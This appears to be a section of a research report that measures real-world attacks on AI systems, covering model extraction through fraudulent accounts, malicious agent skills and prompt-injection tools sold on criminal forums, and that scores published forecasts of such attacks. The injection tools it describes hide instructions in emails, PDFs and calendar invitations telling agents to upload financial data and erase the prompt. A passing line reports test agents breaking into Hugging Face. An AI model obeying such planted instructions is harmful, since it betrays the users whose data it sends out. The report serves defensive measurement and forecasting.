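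The rate of malicious files has been higher among add-ons for agents. In February 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 "skills" in the public collection for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341, and without it the rate would have been about 0.2%. Anyone choosing a skill at random faced a real risk, but the number of malicious skills doesn't show how many criminals were involved.

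Attackers also try to put bad models directly onto other people's servers. Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to create a model with the same name as a well-known one. An attacker might do this to fool the server's users, or just to see whether the server allows it.

### Copying models through their answers

AI providers have the clearest view of model extraction because the queries arrive on their own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get its Gemini models to reveal their reasoning. OpenAI also told a US congressional committee that month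 that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic's case could count as three campaigns, 24,000 accounts or 16 million attempts. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so the company had to link accounts to see the pattern. Better linking would therefore raise the count even if attacks did not increase.

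On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" extraction from American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). The agencies also alleged that the Chinese government may have known (*US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT*, IBTimes UK, 2026). The number of accused companies had doubled since Anthropic's announcement, but the agencies could draw on different evidence from Anthropic's, so the doubling does not show that extraction increased.

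Whether any of this was an attack is disputed. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. On the view that it is not an attack, a customer who pays for answers and trains on them has at most broken a contract, because the model worked as intended and the provider still has it.

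The providers' best argument is that the answers were obtained by deception. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false pretences to get around that restriction is doing more than breaching the terms of service. The loss may also be large, because a competitor can acquire abilities that cost a great deal to develop, but people disagree about that too. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

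A deliberate attempt to copy a model counts as an attack under the definition used for the other streams, whether or not it is illegal. But for measuring growth, it would help to report fraudulent accounts separately from customers who used their own names and broke the terms. Otherwise a provider could add thousands of attacks to the count by tightening its terms. Providers also have a commercial interest in accusing rivals of theft, and they don't publish the total number of exchanges, so nobody outside can tell whether extraction is growing faster than ordinary use.

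### Prompt-injection tools for sale

In August 2026, several news sites reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and Cybersecurity Dive's report both relied on Proofpoint's research, *Notes from Underground*, so they don't confirm it independently.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, found advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices started at around $150 a month. One tool produced emails with white text on a white background. Another made calendar invitations that could enter the victim's calendar before anyone accepted them, and that contained an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the prompt. A third put its instruction in a part of a PDF that, Proofpoint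 concedes, an AI agent might never read.

This is good evidence of sale, discussion and some testing, but not of successful use against victims. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen attackers hide instructions in emails regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change because deceiving people still works so well. Apruzzese and colleagues made the same argument about classifiers in 2022. Sellers may also exaggerate in their advertisements, and a few of them can fill a forum without having many buyers.

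The price still matters because it lowers the startup cost in the economic argument. In the invented example, a $75,000 tool paid for itself after 100,000 attempts. A tool rented for $150 a month would cover its rent after 200 attempts a month, if it worked as advertised. If criminals keep renting these tools for a year or two, that would be some evidence that the tools work as advertised.

### How prompt injection compares

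Prompt injection came first in OWASP's ranking, but it is hard to find in the traffic.

| Observer | What it mostly saw | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, Ollama decoys | Greetings sent to find working models | None reported |
| Elzer and colleagues | Requests for version and model details | Some direct attempts, no indirect ones |
| Zenity, attack attempts | Theft of keys was the largest group described | None reported |
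| Wiz | Cryptocurrency mining and theft of keys | Inferred from commands that agents ran |
| Proofpoint | Attacks aimed at people | Tools on sale |

Wiz reports what it calls blind prompt injection against several agent frameworks. Commands ran on its decoys and contacted an outside address, so the attacker could see that the attempt had worked. Successful intruders then installed mining software. But Wiz did not capture the prompts, and reconstructed a likely one from public examples and the programs that had run. An ordinary flaw that lets an attacker run code might leave similar traces.

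In the data from Elzer and colleagues, 4,148 prompts asked about the model or the machine it ran on. Many just asked which model was answering, and even if all of them were injections, they would make up only 1.4% of the traffic.

Part of the imbalance comes from how the attacks were measured. The Ollama decoys had no real model behind them and read no emails or web pages, so indirect injections could not reach them. Companies that run assistants with access to millions of inboxes are best placed to count indirect injections. They could publish how many they detect per million emails and repeat the count with the same detector a year later.

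## Published forecasts and how they have turned out

Most forecasts of attacks on AI were published before much traffic data was available. Forecasters relied instead on the number of research papers, the history of computer crime, the spread of AI in business or the opinions of experts. Nearly all expected attacks to increase, but few said by how much, by when or whose figures they used. Several of these forecasters sell protection against the attacks they predicted.

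### Shares of an unknown total

The most widely repeated forecast dates from October 2019, when the research and advisory firm Gartner announced its technology trends for 2020. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) predicted that 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. The booklet gives no method. The press release (Gartner, 2019) omits the figure and bases its warning only on exposure, citing a "massive increase in potential points of attack". Such an increase is a reason to expect more attacks, but the 30% figure can't be derived from it.

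Maddox (2019) quotes David Cearley, who edited the booklet, as telling a conference audience that these methods would feature in 30% of "all cyberattacks" by 2022, a much bolder forecast than the booklet's. Even the booklet's narrower phrase is unclear, because its example of an attack is a phishing email written with machine learning, which is a use of AI to attack a person rather than an attack on an AI system.

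The share of attacks that belong to Gartner's three kinds depends heavily on which attacks the total includes. Suppose a year has 300 attacks of those kinds, 200 other attacks on AI systems, 500 attacks that use AI against people and 99,000 cyberattacks that involve no AI.

| What the total includes | Total | Share using the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 500 | 60% |
| Attacks on AI systems and attacks using AI | 1,000 | 30% |
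| All cyberattacks | 100,000 | 0.3% |

With the same 300 attacks, the forecast could be half the true figure, exactly right or 100 times too high, depending on the row. Nobody has published a reliable count of either kind of "AI cyberattack" for 2022, so the booklet's version can't be scored. A partial count would not settle it, because the result also depends on what counts as one attack. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks would outnumber most other records if an analyst counted each one, but would add almost nothing to the total if counted as a single campaign. The share can also rise while attacks fall. If the 300 attacks and the other 700 in the middle row each fell to 200, the share would rise from 30% to 50%.

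Cearley's version, which covered all cyberattacks, was not borne out. It is easier to judge because it would have made attacks on AI one of the main forms of computer crime by 2022. Only five of the 139 practitioners in the survey published that year described an attack on machine learning from any time in the past. In ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*, another Gartner analyst describes prompt-based manipulation and attacks on the infrastructure of generative AI applications as still "emerging and gaining traction".

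The 30% figure stayed in use after the forecast period ended because people who repeated it changed or dropped the date. SC Media presented it as a finding about 2022 from an October 2022 Gartner report. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* printed it with no end date. *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023), published on the website of a company that sells AI security, also gave no end date when it quoted the figure in August 2023, eight months after the forecast period had ended.

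Gartner still forecasts shares of attacks. Its *Emerging Tech Impact Radar*, which the security company Palo Alto Networks promotes on its website, predicts that through 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will use prompt injection to exploit access-control problems. In August, Gartner (2026) reworded this as "access control weaknesses and prompt injections", which could also cover attacks that use only one of the two. Checking either version would require a count of all successful attacks on agents.

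The wording of another prediction changed more. In late 2024 Gartner predicted that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024). In June, Gartner (2026) kept the 25% and the year but referred to breaches through "agent-based attack surfaces" caused partly by poor machine identities. A breach that used an agent's stolen password would fit the new wording better than the old. It is too early to score the prediction, and the result in 2028 may depend on which wording the scorer uses.

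Gartner's *Predicts 2026* forecasts that through 2027, abuses of "task-driven" agents will cost four times as much as abuses of multi-agent systems. Checking this would require the total cost of each kind of abuse, which companies don't normally publish. In March, Gartner (2026) also predicted that AI applications would drive half of all incident-response work by 2028. Companies could check this against their own timesheets, but those would include time spent on accidents and false alarms as well as attacks.

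### A forecast with a baseline

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would suffer at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and that 15% would suffer at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. These are Gartner's most checkable forecasts because they include a population, a threshold, a date and a starting point. But the announcement does not define "minor" or "major" or explain where the 2025 figures came from, and it counts mistakes in ordinary use along with attacks.

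The threshold of five incidents may also make growth look larger than it is. If minor incidents occurred at random and at the same average rate in all applications, 9% of applications would have five or more when the average was about 2.4 incidents each, and 25% would when the average was about 3.4. The share would nearly triple while the average rose by a little over 40%. Real incidents cluster in badly run applications, so the true relationship will differ. A forecast of the average would still have been clearer. The forecast for major incidents has less of this problem because its threshold is a single incident.

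The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry for Gartner's announcement, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026). Anyone who used the monitor's total as evidence that Gartner had been right would therefore be counting the forecast itself.

### Counting research papers

Early forecasters often pointed to the boom in research. For *Machine learning adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb* (KDnuggets, 2021), the technology writer Ben Dickson searched the abstracts on a large public archive of research papers for "adversarial attacks" or "adversarial examples". He found none from 2014 and about 1,100 from 2020. He also searched the US National Vulnerability Database, which had more than 145,000 records of software flaws, and found no entry on either subject. GitHub's list of security advisories and HackerOne's bug reports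 had none either.

Dickson concluded that the industry was failing to track a growing danger. His results could also mean that few attackers were interested, or that databases designed for flaws in code are poorly suited to recording flaws in models. He gives no date for his "ticking time bomb", so a year with few attacks can't count against the forecast. Some later warnings also lack a date. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, says 2026 may be "the quiet before the storm". It is too early to say whether such a worm, an injection that spreads itself from one AI system to the next, will appear.

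The AI security company Adversa made the fullest count, using the same archive, for its 2021 report *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*.

| Year | Papers on AI security | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | 56 | 2.8 |
| 2017 | 218 | 3.9 |
| 2018 | 617 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 1,002 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | Over 1,500 | About 1.5 |

Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* dated the 1,500 papers to 2019, which makes the growth look a year faster than it was. Adversa's paper count for 2020 is more than a third higher than Dickson's for the same archive and year, so papers are hard to count consistently even though they are far easier to find than attacks.

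Adversa's forecast held up as a forecast of research. Adversa expected the total number of papers to double in the coming years, and *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) reports more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024, or about 3,200 a year. The two counts used different searches, but the differences are probably too small to reverse this conclusion.

Papers were a much worse guide to the kinds of attack that followed. Adversa classified the attacks in the research by type, and its classification can be compared roughly with later sources.

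| Attack | Share of attacks in research to 2019 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 81.0% | Real cases, but no entry of its own in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model products |
| Poisoning | 6.8% | Fifth in OWASP's list |
| Model extraction | 1.9% | More than 16 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
| Prompt injection | Not among the ten types listed | First in OWASP's list |

The targets shifted too. Computer vision accounted for 65% of the research and language, including speech recognition, for 13%. By July 2025, generative AI dominated the breaches in Adversa AI's own incident report, *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), and prompt injection was among the top types of attack.

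The emphasis on vision was reasonable at first, because ID.me's face checks and the commercial phishing detector both analysed images. Companies then put language models into their products, which nobody could have predicted from counts of older papers.

Adversa says images dominate because they are easier to attack and make more convincing demonstrations. Researchers study attacks they can test and publish, which are not necessarily the ones criminals can sell. They also have less reason to write about ordinary break-ins, although *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes these as often more practical than mathematical attacks once an attacker has network access.

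The text of Adversa's report was a better guide than its percentages. It warned that language systems would become attractive targets as they matured, and that the small number of papers on stealing data and models could mislead people into thinking those risks were unimportant. Both warnings look good in hindsight, and both relied on judgement that went against the paper counts.

### Comparing AI with earlier targets of crime

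Adversa's co-founder Eugene Neelou told Dark Reading that attacks on AI were not yet numerous, but that it was "only a question of time" before they became "as common as spam or ransomware". The company based this prediction, its best known, on an analogy with earlier decades. It assigned each decade its own security problem: networks in the 1990s, users' devices in the 2000s, applications in the 2010s and AI in the 2020s.

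Spam and ransomware are very different standards. People usually count spam in messages and ransomware in victims, so attacks on AI could become as common as ransomware and still be far less common than spam. The report itself uses another comparison, with compromised accounts and data breaches. None of the three comparisons has a deadline, so the prediction can never be proved wrong. As of December 2026 it has not been borne out, because nobody has shown that attacks on AI have reached any of these levels.

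The analogy is still useful for predicting that attacks will grow, but not when. Criminals did attack earlier technologies once there was money in it, and they now break into AI gateways and resell access to models. But spam and ransomware became common when they became profitable, and nobody knew in 2021 when attacks on AI would become profitable.

Adversa's evidence that incidents were already "skyrocketing" was weak. Its report lists six incidents, including a Tesla crash, a home robot that stopped responding on stage and a shop whose algorithm guessed that customers were pregnant. At most three involved anyone trying to defeat or exploit a system. PortSwigger's *Security industry needs to tackle nascent AI threats before it’s too late* describes Adversa as an AI security start-up and mentions work for a client, so the company stood to gain if readers were alarmed.

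Adversa's forecast for spending was more accurate. The company expected the market for securing AI to reach $2 billion to $6 billion by 2025. Gartner now forecasts $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028, a rise of about 60% in a year. Working back from 2027 at that rate gives about $3.0 billion for 2026 and $1.9 billion for 2025, just below Adversa's range. The two firms may define the market differently, and earlier growth may not have been 60%, but the forecast was at least close. However, spending reflects how worried buyers are, so it can grow without any change in attacks.

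### Reasoning from exposure and incentives

The NCSC is Britain's cybersecurity agency and has no products to sell. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, argues that companies are connecting AI to their data and other systems, and that attackers "will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector". The forecast uses the British government's probability scale, on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more.

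The attacks on Langflow, LiteLLM and Meta's support bot fit the NCSC's forecast, at least outside Britain. But the NCSC gave no frequency, so a handful of cases is enough to make the forecast correct. The assessment is mainly about attacks that use AI, and its bolder forecasts concern those. The NCSC considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, which now looks too cautious because OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

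HiddenLayer published six predictions for 2025. Pearcy (2025), in *AI Security*, lists them on a page dated 19 March, when more than a fifth of the year had passed. Two are about attacks on AI, two are mainly about attacks that use AI, such as deepfakes and fraud, and two are about what defenders would do.

HiddenLayer predicted that AI agents would become targets and that phishing and data leaks through them would be a "hot topic". That prediction held, as EchoLeak became public in June and the tampering with Amazon Q in July. However, neither had a known victim, and research alone can make a topic hot. HiddenLayer also predicted that attacks on computers with built-in AI would "intensify" through tampering with local models, poisoning, injected emails and flaws in AI software. It gave no starting level, so this prediction can't be scored. The probing that GreyNoise recorded from October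 2025 doesn't settle the question, because the company's decoys imitated exposed servers rather than computers with built-in AI.

Google's forecast has a better argument behind it. In April 2026 Google wrote that it expected the scale and sophistication of attempted indirect prompt injections to grow "in the near future". It reasoned, as in the attacker's formula, that more capable AI systems are worth more to an attacker and that automation makes attacks cheaper. It had also measured a 32% rise over three months. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* took the post as proof that the problem was no longer confined to the laboratory, which is a stronger conclusion than Google's finding of experiments and pranks.

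The two campaigns that Zscaler documented in July and the injection tools that Proofpoint found on sale in August give early support to the forecast about sophistication. It is too early to judge the forecast about scale, because no one has published a comparable later count. Google could produce one by running the same scan on newer editions of the archive.

### Expert opinion and prediction markets

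At a machine-learning conference in 2025, a researcher informally asked 22 colleagues what was the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) reports their answers, most of them with names. Some people gave more than one answer. About a dozen named malicious code written by a hijacked coding agent, and about as many named stolen data. Five expected widespread influence on people's opinions and purchases, and three expected direct losses of money.

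These specialists were roughly right about the kinds of attack. The tampering with Amazon Q targeted a coding assistant, and EchoLeak closely matched Jagielski's example of an email assistant that leaks private messages. They expected harm somewhat earlier than it came. The clearest loss of money, a reported $200,000 transfer by a Grok-linked bot, did not happen until the following May.

The sceptics in the poll made predictions that were easier to check. Yiming Zhang guessed that damage would stay below $10 million by the end of 2025. The well-known cases from that year are consistent with this, but nobody has added up the unreported ones. Juliette Pluto predicted that no single indirect injection in the wild would be reported by two major publications, which anyone with access to newspaper archives could check. Javier Rando expected criminals to find other attacks that were more profitable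 and took less effort. In August 2026, Proofpoint gave much the same explanation for why injected emails were scarce.

People who create a prediction market have to write down what would count. On Manifold, where traders bet with play money, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* listed any incident involving prompt injection in a working product as one possible outcome. In May 2025, traders put the probability at 70%. To qualify, an injection had to be deliberate and confirmed, and it had to affect other users. Revealing a chatbot's hidden instructions did not count. These rules still leave room for argument, because the instructions in Amazon Q reached other users' computers but, according to Amazon, never ran.

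Traders had similar trouble with the Manifold market *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack*. They debated whether an agent that only clicked a bad link had been scammed. One suggested accepting whatever a reliable news outlet called it, which would have made the result depend on journalists' choice of words.

A third market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, resolves "yes" only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack took a model's weights. The probability was 41% in May 2026, but one trader estimated about 25% and another 18%, partly because several things must happen in turn. If there were a 50% chance of a theft, a 60% chance that the victim noticed it and a 60% chance that the victim then announced it, the probability of an announcement would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%.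 A "no" would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had stolen any weights.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack targeting AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. Like the market on stolen weights, this question concerns one dramatic event and would help little in estimating how often ordinary attacks occur. The market on incidents in 2025 has only 27 traders and the one on stolen weights only 36, so a few people can move the price.

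### What the forecasters got right and wrong

| Forecast | Main basis | Does the forecaster sell defences? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2019: 30% of "AI cyberattacks" | Exposure | Sells research and advice | Impossible to score |
| Cearley, in Maddox, 2019: 30% of all cyberattacks | Exposure | Sells research and advice | Not borne out |
| KDnuggets, 2021: a "ticking time bomb" | Paper counts | No | Impossible to score |
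| Neelou, in Dark Reading, 2021: as common as spam or ransomware | Paper counts and analogy | Yes | Not borne out so far; no deadline |
| Intelligent CXO, 2024: Gartner's 25% of breaches by 2028 | Exposure | Sells research and advice | Too early |
| Pearcy, 2025: agents as a target | Exposure | Yes | Borne out as a topic, with little known harm that year |
| Pearcy, 2025: more attacks on AI computers | Exposure | Yes | Impossible to score |
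| NCSC, 2025: attackers will exploit AI systems | Exposure | No | Borne out, but an easy test |
| Jagielski, 2025: malicious code and stolen data | Expert opinion | Some work for AI companies | Right in kind, early on harm |
| Gartner, 2026: 25% of applications with five incidents | Exposure, with a baseline | Sells research and advice | Too early |
| Gartner, 2026: over half of successful attacks on agents | Not published | Sells research and advice | Too early, and probably impossible to score |
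| Google, 2026: more and better injections | Incentives and a trend | Yes, along with AI | Early support on sophistication; too early on scale |

Vague forecasts came true most often. A few cases were enough to make the NCSC's and HiddenLayer's forecasts correct, whereas Cearley predicted a specific size and date and was wrong about both. Ranking forecasters by how many of their predictions came true is therefore unfair to those who made specific ones.

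The forecasts from 2019 to 2021 were most wrong about which kinds of attack would occur. They included misleading inputs and tampering with training data, but omitted plain-language injection and contained little about stolen keys. Model theft is a partial exception. Gartner included it in 2019, and if copying a model through its answers counts as theft, it became one of the largest documented forms of activity against AI in 2026, about four years later than forecast.

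Commercial interest does not explain all the errors. Dickson was as alarmed as Adversa despite having no product to sell, and some of the most sceptical people in the poll worked on AI security. Commercial interest has a clearer influence on which forecasts companies repeat. Security vendors benefit from quoting Gartner's 30% and have little reason to point out that the forecast was for 2022.

### Writing a forecast that someone can score

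A useful forecast fixes the detector, the population, the date and the probability before anyone knows the result. The search of Common Crawl by Khodayari and colleagues offers a starting point, since it found injections on about 11.5 of every million hosts in October 2025. A forecaster might write:

*A search of the October 2027 edition of Common Crawl, with the same 3,963 phrases and the same rules for confirming a match, will find injections on at least 23 of every million hosts. Probability: 70%.*

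Anyone could check this forecast, because the archive is public. Searching for fixed phrases keeps improvements in search methods from affecting the result, and using a rate adjusts for the archive's growth. Two reviewers who don't know the forecast should confirm the injections. The main weakness is that most of these injections come from site owners with no criminal aim. A forecast limited to theft and destruction would be closer to what security managers fear, but it would rest on so few hosts that one person could decide the result.

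The Brier score measures how good the probability was. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Manifold's 70% forecast on prompt injection would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

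The squared gap rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% can expect the same Brier score (lower is better) as one who says 50%. Exaggeration shows up only over many forecasts. If ten events each get a 70% forecast and seven happen, the average score is 0.21. If only four happen, it is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by saying 50% every time.

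Even unskilled forecasters score well on easy questions. A 95% forecast that attackers would exploit AI systems somewhere by 2027 gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025, but almost any security specialist would have given the same forecast. Scores are therefore worth comparing only between people who answered the same questions.

A single yes-or-no question also gives little information about the size of the growth. The forecaster could add a second probability to the Common Crawl example, such as 20% that the rate reaches at least five times its 2025 level. If the rate then tripled, the two forecasts would score 0.09 and 0.04. If it rose sixfold, they would score 0.09 and 0.64, because the forecaster was right about the direction but badly underestimated the growth.
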